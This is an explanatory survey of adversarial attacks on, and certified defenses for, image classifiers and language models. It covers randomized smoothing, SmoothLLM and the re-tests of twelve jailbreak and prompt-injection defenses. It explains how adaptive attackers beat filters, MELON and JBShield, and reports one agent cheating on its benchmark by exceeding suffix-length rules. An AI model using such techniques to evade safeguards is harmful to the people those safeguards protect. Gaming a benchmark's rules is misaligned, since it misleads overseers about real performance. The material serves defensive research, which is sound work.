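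The error-correcting-codes paper reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half the full brightness range. Changes that large can turn any image into the same flat gray, so no classifier could do better than guessing, which gives about 10% accuracy with ten classes. The designers noted that accuracy fell as the limit on pixel changes rose, and took this as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same figures as a sign of gradient masking and traced the problem to a chain of logarithms and exponentials in the code.

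If an adaptive attack barely beats an oblivious one, the test deserves a closer look, but it wasn't necessarily weak. When a defense differs from an ordinary classifier only in having better-trained parameters, a standard white-box attack already targets the whole defense, and there may be little left to adapt. The comparison is more informative when the defense has a separate component, such as blending or a detector, that the oblivious attack doesn't target.

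### Adversarial training

Two of the nine defenses from 2018 held up, and both used *adversarial training*. The designer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. In the version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, training looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimize the worst loss an attacker can cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big].$$

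The inner maximum is over all changes $\delta$ that alter each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so the designer approximates it with projected gradient descent.

Adversarial training has to generate new attacks after every update because the model keeps changing. The two neural-network detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke with 100% success had also trained on adversarial images, but their designers had made those images in advance by attacking the original classifier. The detectors learned to recognize a fixed set of attacks, much like a defense tuned to a static benchmark.

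Against changes of about 8/255, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for Madry and colleagues' model on CIFAR-10. Their attacks did not contradict the designers' claims, and the designers had already checked for the usual signs of gradient masking. But this still means that an attacker could fool the model on more than half of the images. The number is also from 2018 and only an upper limit on the model's true robustness. (Randomized smoothing, by contrast, comes with a proof.)

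Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training only against small changes to every pixel gives limited protection when the attacker is constrained differently, such as by the total change across the image. Researchers at the time also found adversarial training hard to scale to ImageNet, a much larger set of photos.

The robustness gained from adversarial training depends partly on the strength of the attack used in training. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30% with a stronger attack, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the model never learned to resist a stronger one. ME-Net and k-winners-take-all had the same problem in 2020, and they too made the combined system less robust than adversarial training alone.

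### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that people would always have to design adaptive attacks by hand. AutoAttack, the leading automated attack suite, only partly broke two of the defenses that the researchers broke completely. A fixed suite can't include an attack for every defense, but an AI agent can read a defense's code and write an attack for it, which is closer to what the researchers did.

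In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could break such defenses unaided. They searched hundreds of thousands of papers for defenses with public code and ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified defenses from a self-study course. The agent gets the defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return the images with changes no larger than a set limit. It succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

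In the first version, from March 2025, the agent that did best on the real defenses used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and worked in four stages. It got 31 of the 51 defenses into usable form, obtained gradients for 22, carried out a one-step attack on 13, and broke 11. When a defense's gradients were useless for an attack, the agent never found a way around the problem. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the TensorFlow library.

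By July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) had reported that a group of agents together broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the course exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Much of the gap arises because the real code is messier. A success on the benchmark does not definitively break the published defense, because the team sometimes used simplified versions or settings that may not have been the best.

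Those scores are for models from mid-2025, and agents have since become better at attack research. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started with a library of existing attacks on language models and repeatedly proposed, coded and tested new ones without human help. Their algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods in white-box tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection. However, improving general attack methods is a different task from finding the flaw in a particular defense.

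## Certified robustness and the attacks a certificate covers

The evidence for most of those image defenses came only from tests, and no test can include every attack. A certificate instead relies on a proof that covers every attack within stated limits, whether the attacker is oblivious or adaptive, has the model's parameters, or invents a new method. But the proof depends on assumptions, including some about the attacker.

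### Randomized smoothing

In 2019, *randomized smoothing* was the only certified defense that anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet photos. It turns any classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image $x$, runs $f$ on each copy, and takes the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

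Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. If an attacker alters the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies also moves slightly and still mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change much.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how much protection this guarantees. Suppose the top label has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other label has at most $p_B$. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same label after any change shorter than

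$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is about 0.64.

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all color values, with full brightness counting as 1. Changing 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 gives a length of about 1. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 can change all 3,072 values by up to 8 steps each, which gives a length of up to about 1.74, so a certified radius of 0.64 covers only some of those attacks.

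The proof is easiest to see with two labels. The defender knows only that $f$ gives the right label to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues ask which classifier with that property would do worst after the attacker changes the image by $\delta$. By an argument similar to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart, it is one with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, because the attacker's change then pushes the cloud straight toward the boundary. This classifier still gives the right label to a share

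$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the copies, which is more than half as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The actual network must do at least as well. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works or how the attacker found $\delta$. It also gives the largest possible radius for a defender who knows only these probabilities, since the worst classifier fails just beyond it.

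The noise makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, and accuracy without an attack was 67%. At a radius of 2, these figures fell to 19% and 57%. The defender also has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which more samples can reduce.

### Images outside the certified distance

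A certificate applies to the image the classifier receives. A radius of 0.64 means every image within that distance of it gets the same label, but the label may be wrong. The defender doesn't have the original photo, so they can't check how far the attacker has moved the image from it.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) used this to obtain false certificates in *Breaking certified defenses*. Their *Shadow Attack* makes changes that exceed the certified radius but are hard for people to notice. The changes vary smoothly across the image and affect red, green and blue about equally, so they look like natural shading. The attack optimizes over 400 noisy copies of the image at once so that the classifier gives them the same wrong label, because more consistent labels produce a larger certified radius.

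In one ImageNet example, the original photo had a certified radius of 0.13, while the altered one had the wrong label and a radius of 0.24. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.5, the average radius was 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for natural ones, and attacked images also had the larger average at the other three noise levels. The results were weaker on ImageNet, where attacked images had a slightly larger average radius at the lowest noise level but averaged 0.38 at 0.5, against 0.61 for natural images. To save computing time, the researchers tried only ten of the possible wrong labels on ImageNet.

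Every false certificate was "still technically correct", as Ghiasi and colleagues put it, because no image within the stated radius had a different label. The attack fell outside the defense's threat model, so it didn't break the defense. But a defender usually cares whether a person would notice the change, and Euclidean distance measures that poorly. A defender also can't treat a large radius as evidence that the label is right.

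### Attacks spread over a sequence of decisions

An agent that plays a game or controls a robot receives one observation after another and acts on each. Suppose an attacker can alter the observations, with a limit $B$ on the total change over the whole episode:

$$\sqrt{\|\delta_1\|^2 + \|\delta_2\|^2 + \dots + \|\delta_t\|^2} \le B.$$

The attacker can save this budget for important moments, such as when the ball approaches the paddle in the video game Pong.

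If a defender adds Gaussian noise to every observation and treats the whole series as one large image, the proof behind the image certificate doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the agent's actions. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) explains why. The proof compares a cloud of noisy inputs with the same cloud shifted by a fixed amount. In a sequence, the agent's first action can reveal something about the noise in its first observation, and the attacker can use this when altering the second. For example, the attacker might raise the second observation if the first noise value was positive and lower it if it was negative. The two halves of the cloud then move in opposite directions, so the result isn't a shifted Gaussian. The original proof would still cover an attacker who chose every alteration in advance.

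Kumar and colleagues repair the certificate with an adaptive version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma. They first show that the attacker gains nothing by choosing alterations at random, because at least one outcome of the random choices does as much damage as the average. They then work backward from the end of the episode. Once the earlier events are fixed, the remaining noise is still Gaussian, and the worst possible damage depends only on the length of the remaining alterations, not their direction. The proof can therefore move the last alteration's share of the budget to the step before without changing the worst case. Repeating this moves the whole budget to the first observation, before the attacker has learned anything about the noise, and leaves an ordinary shifted Gaussian.

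The final bound has the same form as the one for images. If the agent reaches some goal with probability at least $p$ under noise alone, it reaches that goal under attack with probability at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

For example, an agent that wins 90% of its games with noise of 0.5 will win at least 75% against any attacker with a total budget of 0.3. The goal can also be to earn a total reward above some threshold. Kumar and colleagues apply the bound to every threshold and combine the results into a guarantee on the average total reward. This guarantee holds even if the attacker changes some of the agent's actions.

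The guarantee here is as strong against an adaptive attacker as against an oblivious one, although showing this required a new proof. The agent draws fresh noise for each observation, so learning about past noise doesn't help the attacker predict future noise. A linear sketch, by contrast, reuses the same secret matrix.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on four simple games and control tasks. In a one-point version of Pong and in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average reward was higher than the reward an undefended agent received under attack. The guarantee was useless for a full game of Pong, which continues until one side scores 21 points, because the proof has to cover games in which one early alteration ruins everything that follows. In Pong, losing one point barely affects the next, so an attacker needs a larger budget for a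 longer game, but the certificate doesn't reflect this.

The researchers also attacked the smoothed agents and did much less damage than the certificates allow. They couldn't tell whether the certificates were too cautious or the attack was too weak.

### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted smoothing to defend against jailbreaks. It was designed mainly for attacks such as GCG, an automated search that appends a suffix of apparently meaningless characters to a harmful request. Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2, both open models. But randomly changing 10% of the suffix's characters could reduce the success rate to below 1%.

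SmoothLLM uses this fragility as follows:

1. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly changes a percentage $q$ of the characters in each copy.
2. It gets the model's response to each copy, and a judge decides which responses are jailbroken.
3. If more than half are jailbroken, it returns one of those responses. Otherwise it returns one of the others.

With more than six copies and random character swaps, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models.

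The certificate assumes that the suffix is *k-unstable*, which means the jailbreak fails if at least $k$ characters of the suffix change and works otherwise. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one altered copy resists the jailbreak. The probability that the whole defense succeeds is then

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

This is the chance that at least half of the copies resist, since a tie counts as a success. With ten copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, the defense succeeds 99.4% of the time. If an attacker builds a suffix to survive random changes and reduces $\alpha$ to 0.3, the defense succeeds 15% of the time. A single altered copy would resist 30% of the time, so voting weakens the protection in this case.

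A small difference in the suffix can greatly change the level of protection. In Robey and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If the suffix fails after eight changes, $\alpha$ is about 0.78 and ten copies give 99% protection. If it fails only after eleven changes, $\alpha$ is about 0.21 and protection falls to 4%.

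Cohen and colleagues' certificate for images is based on how the classifier votes on the image it receives, and it covers every change within a certain distance. SmoothLLM's certificate, by contrast, depends on how fragile the attacker's suffix is. Robey and colleagues measured fragility on suffixes found by a search against an undefended model, and nothing in that search favored suffixes that survive typing errors.

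Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack. GCG relies on gradients, which SmoothLLM's random character changes don't provide, so they attacked a similar system that smooths over tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, and used the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. These worked no better than suffixes made for the undefended model. This is only weak evidence that sturdier suffixes don't exist, because the search never ran on SmoothLLM itself. In the tests of image classifiers, an adaptive attack that did no better than an oblivious one was also a warning sign.

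Some jailbreaks don't have a fragile suffix. PAIR rewrites the whole prompt in ordinary language, and its success rate against Vicuna and GPT-4 fell by only about half when Robey and colleagues added SmoothLLM.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested fluent jailbreaks of this kind on six newer open models. The 100 prompts, mostly from public sources, relied on methods such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. The attacker did not know which defense was in place. The jailbreaks succeeded 15.2% of the time with SmoothLLM and 13.3% without it. An oblivious attacker was enough because the prompts didn't meet the certificate's condition.

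The small increase, 11 conversations out of 600, probably does not mean that SmoothLLM does harm. Erase-and-Check, another defense in the study, can only block prompts, yet one model's rate rose from 0% to 11% under it. Some of the differences must therefore come from random variation or errors by the automated judge.

Erase-and-Check also has a certificate, which doesn't assume that the suffix is fragile. The defense deletes tokens from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the attacker added at most $d$ tokens and the defense deletes up to $d$, one shortened version is the original harmful request. The filter therefore catches these attacks at least as often as plain harmful requests, whatever suffix the attacker chose. But a role-play prompt has no suffix to delete. Pratap and colleagues measured the same 13.2% success rate whether the defense erased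 up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

### A probabilistic version of SmoothLLM's certificate

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the k-unstable assumption fails even for GCG. As more characters change, the attack's success rate declines gradually instead of dropping to zero at a fixed point. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, *(k, ε)-unstable*, under which a copy with at least $k$ changed suffix characters still produces a jailbreak with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The chance that one copy resists is then at least

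$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,P(\text{at least } k \text{ suffix characters change}),$$

and the majority-vote formula stays the same.

To find $k$ and $\varepsilon$, the defender runs known attacks and fits a curve to the results. For GCG on Llama 2 with random character swaps, the fitted success rate after $k$ changes was

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013.$$

A defender who accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$ needs $k$ to be at least 5.49, which rounds up to 6. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate that ten copies are then typically enough for 95% protection. PAIR is less fragile and would require a larger $k$.

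This version describes measured attacks more accurately but depends on them just as much. If an attacker finds a suffix that still works on 70% of heavily altered copies, the true $\varepsilon$ is 0.7, whatever the defender measured with GCG. Assuming lighter changes don't stop the attack more often, $\alpha$ is then at most about 0.3, and ten copies give at most about 15% protection. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their fitted curves may not hold for other attacks or models. Their threat model also excludes an attacker who adjusts the suffix to the altered copies while the defense is running.

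### Attacks and certificates as two bounds

An attack gives an upper bound on a defense's true robustness, and a certificate gives a lower bound. Suppose an allowed attack breaks a defense on 30 of 100 prompts, and a certificate proves that no allowed attack works on 10 others. The number of prompts on which no allowed attack works is then between 10 and 70. Stronger attacks or better proofs can narrow that range.

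Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied both attacks on language-model defenses and certificates for them. Their attack adds 20 tokens to a harmful request and searches for the most effective ones. They tested it on 50 requests from the standard AdvBench set and counted a response as robust if it contained a typical refusal phrase. This scoring can count a harmless answer as a successful attack if it lacks such a phrase.

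The researchers tested four deterministic defenses on three small open models. One of the defenses was a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model rates as improbable. When the attacker prepared the suffixes on an undefended Llama-3-8B, the defended model refused all 50 requests. When the attacker ran the same kind of search on the whole defended system, the system refused none. Robustness fell to 0% in eleven of the twelve combinations of defense and model, and to 2% in the other.

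A closer comparison on Llama-3-8B with the perplexity filter limited each search to 100 steps. Attacks that targeted only the model succeeded 8% of the time, while attacks that targeted the full system succeeded 88% of the time. The higher rate depended on correcting for tokenization, because a suffix sent as text can split into different tokens than it did during the search. Without this correction, the attack on the full system succeeded only 9% of the time, so a careless adaptive attack can look as weak as an oblivious one.

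Three randomized defenses, including SmoothLLM, still had measured robustness of 62% to 88%. Chen and colleagues consider these figures much too high. Twenty tokens are enough for an instruction to refuse the request and explain its danger, which could make a harmful request look harmless to a safety detector. The researchers suspect that the randomness made working suffixes harder to find without eliminating them, much as gradient masking did in image classifiers.

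For the lower bound, they certified safety detectors that flag harmful prompts. A smoothed detector scores many randomly changed copies of a prompt and flags the prompt if the average score exceeds a threshold. As with images, they measured the smoothed detector's score on the original prompt and calculated how far any attacker could lower it by replacing $d$ tokens.

The calculation is simplest if the random changes consist of hiding each token with probability $\beta$. With probability $\beta^d$, this hides all $d$ tokens that the attacker replaced, and the copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. The proof assumes that the attacker could fool the detector on all the other copies. If the original score was $p_A$, the score after the attack is therefore at least

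$$p_A - (1-\beta^d).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a perfect original score of 1, this guarantees a score of 0.01 after two replacements, 0.0001 after four and 0.00001 after five.

A guarantee this small is useful only if the detector's threshold is even smaller, and Chen and colleagues set theirs at 0.000046. With random token replacement instead of hiding, the GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens, so on average it would still flag a request after an attacker replaced any two tokens. In a setting meant to represent suffix attacks, the Llama-3-8B detector had an average radius of 6.41 tokens. That figure counts replaced tokens only in the padding and in the part of the original prompt after its first ten tokens, so it doesn't mean that the certificate covers every added suffix of six tokens.

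At this threshold, the detector has to flag any prompt that looks harmful in more than about 1 in 22,000 altered copies. The researchers chose the threshold using harmless prompts from one benchmark and caution that this doesn't show how many false alarms it would cause elsewhere. When they raised it to 0.1 in a check of the first setting, the average radii fell to zero.

The attacks add 20 tokens and test whether the whole system refuses, while the certificates cover only a detector, and only when a few tokens are replaced, not inserted or deleted. For SmoothLLM on Llama-3-8B, the study therefore shows that at most 64% of the requests are safe from 20-token suffixes, but gives no lower bound for these attacks.

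A better proof could add little to the certified radius for requests as short as those in AdvBench. The researchers estimate that an attacker can replace about 2.12 tokens on average before the request stops being harmful, so a radius of 2.02 is already close to the limit. Longer prompts leave more room. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.6 tokens, while the Llama-3-8B detector's radius rose only to 6.6. Counting tokens is also a poor measure of how much a request has changed. Someone who rewrites a request as a role-play still asks for the same thing but replaces far more tokens than any of these certificates cover.

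## Twelve jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses tested again

Without certificates that cover this kind of rewriting, developers have to rely on tests. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations published new tests of twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The study later appeared at the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

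Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had bypassed all eight prompt-injection defenses they tested, with attack success rates consistently above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*).

### One loop and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues did not need a fundamentally new attack. They describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a loop with four steps:

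1. Propose some candidate inputs.
2. Score each one by sending it to the defended system and measuring how close it came to the goal.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the method for producing candidates, and start again.

They ran this loop with four kinds of attacker, which differ mainly in how they come up with candidates.

The gradient attacker was GCG, which needs white-box access. It uses gradients to estimate which token replacements will help, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable because changing even one word can have large and unpredictable effects. They used GCG on only one defense.

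The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model without safety training. It proposes an attack, receives the response and a score, and tries again, making five attempts per session. It gets 32 sessions per target, and training then updates its parameters to favor attacks that scored well. It also receives the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense. The scores depend partly on the probability that the target model assigns to the desired output, and users of a finished product often can't see that probability.

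The search attacker keeps a pool of past attempts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to write better ones. Another model grades each result from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure would not show which failed attempts came close. The search is limited to 800 queries per scenario.

The fourth attacker was a crowd of more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

### The defenses and how they failed

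Eight of the twelve defenses were tested against the search attacker on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks with tools such as email and a calendar. Some of the content the agent reads contains an attacker's instruction, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries it out. AgentDojo includes its own fixed attacks, and the table compares one of them with the adaptive attack. The other four defenses were tested on different benchmarks.

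| Defense | How it works | Fixed AgentDojo attack | Adaptive attack | Attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 30% | 100% | Search |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | Search |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% | Search |
| RPO | Adds protective text tuned on known attacks | n/a | 98% | Reinforcement learning |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt harmful internal states | n/a | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
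| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | n/a | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 5% | 96% | Search |
| Protect AI | Filters inputs with a small classifier | 15% | 90% | Search |
| PromptGuard | Filters inputs with a small classifier | 26% | 94% | Search |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs with a small classifier | 0% | 71% | Search |
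| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% | Search |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret task | n/a | Bypassed every time | Reinforcement learning |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request | 0% | 89% | Search |

The AgentDojo figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except that MetaSecAlign is a model of its own, a version of Llama 3.3 70B.

Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO only change the prompt. Nasr and colleagues mention fixed-attack success rates as low as 1% for the first two, but with Gemini these were barely better than no defense. Spotlighting reached 1% when they combined it with MetaSecAlign, which let through only 5% by itself. Many of the adaptive attacks presented the malicious action as a step required for the user's own task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the action appears to be part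 of that request. RPO's designers had tuned its protective text on existing jailbreaks, and it failed against new ones. GCG also beat it, with a 96% success rate.

StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers instead train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo. Most of the reinforcement-learning attacker's attempts on these defenses imitated system-level instructions. Nasr and colleagues compare the defenses' failures to those of image classifiers trained on attacks made in advance.

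*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler had already broken Circuit Breakers, with 100% success on both released models, by making three changes to an attack the defense's designers had used themselves. But that attack directly altered the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which a person typing text cannot do. The attack by Nasr and colleagues used ordinary text and also succeeded 100% of the time, so the defense fails under the narrower threat model too.

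Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained to tell harmless text from known attacks. The search attacker got past them with text that resembled routine workplace notes, which a filter can hardly block without also blocking real notes. PIGuard did best of the twelve defenses, but Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, down from 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues say that all the filters substantially reduce usefulness, although in their results PromptGuard lowered Gemini's completion rate by only two percentage points. They still think filters have some value for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

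Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the text contains an injection that takes over the detector, the detector should fail to repeat the word. It was trained with adaptive attackers in mind and reportedly missed almost nothing, even against GCG and some hand-designed adaptive attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker failed at first, then found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly refined them. The final attacks redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it, and the protected model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

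AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so its results could not show whether any defense helped. But the search attacker succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model.

### MELON with and without knowledge of the defense

MELON relies on the idea that a planted instruction will affect an agent whatever the user asked for. It runs the agent normally and records every tool call, such as sending an email. It then runs the agent again on the same retrieved content, but replaces the user's request with a request to summarize that content. Summarizing shouldn't require sending an email, so if the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction probably came from the content, and MELON raises an alarm.

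With Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time against MELON. The search attacker had no information about MELON but had access to the agent's responses, and it succeeded 76% of the time. Some of its attacks happened to trigger the malicious action only in the first run, so MELON had nothing to match.

Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the MELON paper and code. The attacker soon began to write conditional instructions that apply when the agent is working on the user's real request but not when it is summarizing. The success rate rose to 95%, compared with 100% for the same search against the model without MELON.

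Most of the increase came before the attacker knew anything about the defense. The first step, from 23% to 76%, combines the effects of feedback, a more capable attack method and many more tries, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Knowledge of MELON added the last 19 points. A designer who tests with an automated search that has no information about the defense can therefore still overestimate the protection, here by a factor of almost five. MELON stopped 24% of attacks in that test, but only 5% when the attacker knew about the defense.

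The hidden summary request isn't a secret in Kerckhoffs's sense, because it is part of a published design and replacing it with another unrelated request would still leave a difference between the two runs that an attacker could exploit.

### The human contest

Contestants wrote text for the agent to encounter and could watch its reasoning and tool calls as it responded. They didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defense. The competition had 40 challenges. Shorter successful attacks scored higher, so contestants kept revising attacks that already worked.

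The human contestants and the search attacker had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. That rate is lower than most in the table because these scenarios also used other models, including GPT-5. The comparison favors the humans, since up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search ran once, without restarting. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

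MELON did make individual submissions less likely to succeed in this challenge. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% with MELON. But an attacker needs only one working attack and can then reuse it.

These rates are a poor way to rank defenses. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. A filter that blocks some attacks shouldn't make the rest more effective, so the difference more likely comes from who entered each challenge and how often they resubmitted attacks that worked.

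### How far the results reach

Nasr and colleagues picked the twelve defenses to cover different techniques, so the results don't show what share of all published defenses would fail. They left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent commits to a plan before reading untrusted content, because their attacks could not succeed in most of the chosen tasks. They also warn against ranking the twelve by success rate, since the benchmarks and attackers differed.

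Although the researchers allowed large budgets, the search attacker often needed few queries. In the scenarios it broke with Gemini 2.5 Pro, its median number of queries before the first success was 14 against Spotlighting, 20 against MELON and 46 against PIGuard. A stronger assumption is that the attacker sees how the agent responds. Someone who plants an instruction in a stranger's inbox usually can't see how the stranger's agent responds, though they may be able to practise on their own account with the same product.

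Some combinations of model and defense held up better. The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini 47% of the time with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard, compared with 75% without a defense. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these rates but did not test this.

Automated scoring was another source of error. When attacking StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times. Because language models tend to echo repetition, this raised its score without exposing a real weakness. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases. In the contest, AgentDojo's automatic checks sometimes failed, and human judges ruled on appeals.

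### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

Nasr and colleagues barely used gradient attacks, but AI agents have since improved them considerably. In *Claudini*, agents wrote algorithms that search for an effective suffix. In one experiment, they developed the algorithms by trying to make three small models output random strings of tokens. The researchers then ran the best algorithms on MetaSecAlign, a model the agents had never seen, from a different model family.

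The goal was to make MetaSecAlign print one particular word instead of following the user's instruction. The best existing method, after automatic tuning of its settings, succeeded on 82% of 50 test cases. The best algorithms from two of the agents, which used Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, succeeded on all 50. Printing a word is a simpler goal than making an agent send an email, and the attack requires access to the model's parameters. But nobody had to study how MetaSecAlign works, because its protection lies entirely in its parameters.

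Another experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agents developed their algorithms using a single harmful request. On 40 other requests, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing method got past the classifier 48% of the time and the best new one 80%.

Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning published methods, and the agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks. In one run, after an agent ran out of real improvements, it began to cheat, for example by using longer suffixes than the rules allowed. This raised its score on the training example but not on new ones. Even so, *Claudini* argues that a new defense should at least withstand attacks developed this way. Such a test would take much less expert time than the manual work in earlier re-evaluations.

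### JBShield broken and rebuilt

JBShield looks for jailbreaks in a model's internal states, the numbers that the model computes as it processes a prompt. It measures a "toxic" signal, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and a "jailbreak" signal, which separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. It flags a prompt only if both signals are above their thresholds. Its designers reported that an adaptive attack had a 0% success rate against it on Llama-3-8B, but Derya and Sunar note that the designers described the attack only briefly and had released no code for it.

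Derya and Sunar built their own attack in stages, using 100 harmful requests. They first changed GCG's objective so that it weakened the internal pattern associated with refusing. This made the model more likely to answer, but JBShield detected nearly all of the prompts, and only 6% of the suffixes worked. They then targeted JBShield's signals directly. Lowering the toxic signal alone was enough to avoid detection, because JBShield flags a prompt only when it finds both signals, and 50% of these suffixes worked. Many of the others avoided detection but didn't get a harmful answer. The final attack combined the two objectives and had a success rate of 53.4%.

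The combination may have helped less than those percentages suggest, because they are shares of the suffixes each search produced, and the searches produced different numbers of suffixes. The attack on the toxic signal and the combined attack each worked for 47 of the 100 requests (50% of 94 suffixes and 53.4% of 88, respectively). The main weakness was the rule that both signals must be high. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples didn't fix this, and the combined attack still succeeded 44% to 64% of the time. JBShield can also adjust the model's internal states to restore a refusal, but with this feature on, the original combined attack still succeeded 31% of the time.

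Derya and Sunar's replacement, *Representation Trajectory Verification*, measures the refusal pattern at the last five tokens of the prompt, at three depths in the model, which gives 15 numbers. It compares these with the numbers for ordinary harmless and ordinary harmful requests, and flags a prompt that is unlike both. With its threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught all 164 prompts from the earlier attack. Derya and Sunar then attacked it with full knowledge of its design and settings. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. They explain that an attacker has to weaken the refusal pattern to get an answer, but doing so makes the 15 numbers less like those of a harmless prompt.

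The result is promising, but an outside team could try several obvious improvements to the attack. Derya and Sunar tried five values for the weight the attack gives to avoiding detection, and the smallest did best, so an even smaller one might do better. The attack also imitated only harmless prompts, but the detector lets through anything that resembles an ordinary harmful request too. The new detector was worse than JBShield at catching some existing jailbreaks. It caught 58% of PAIR's fluent prompts, while JBShield caught 77%. All of these tests used one model.

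### Whether layered safeguards fail together

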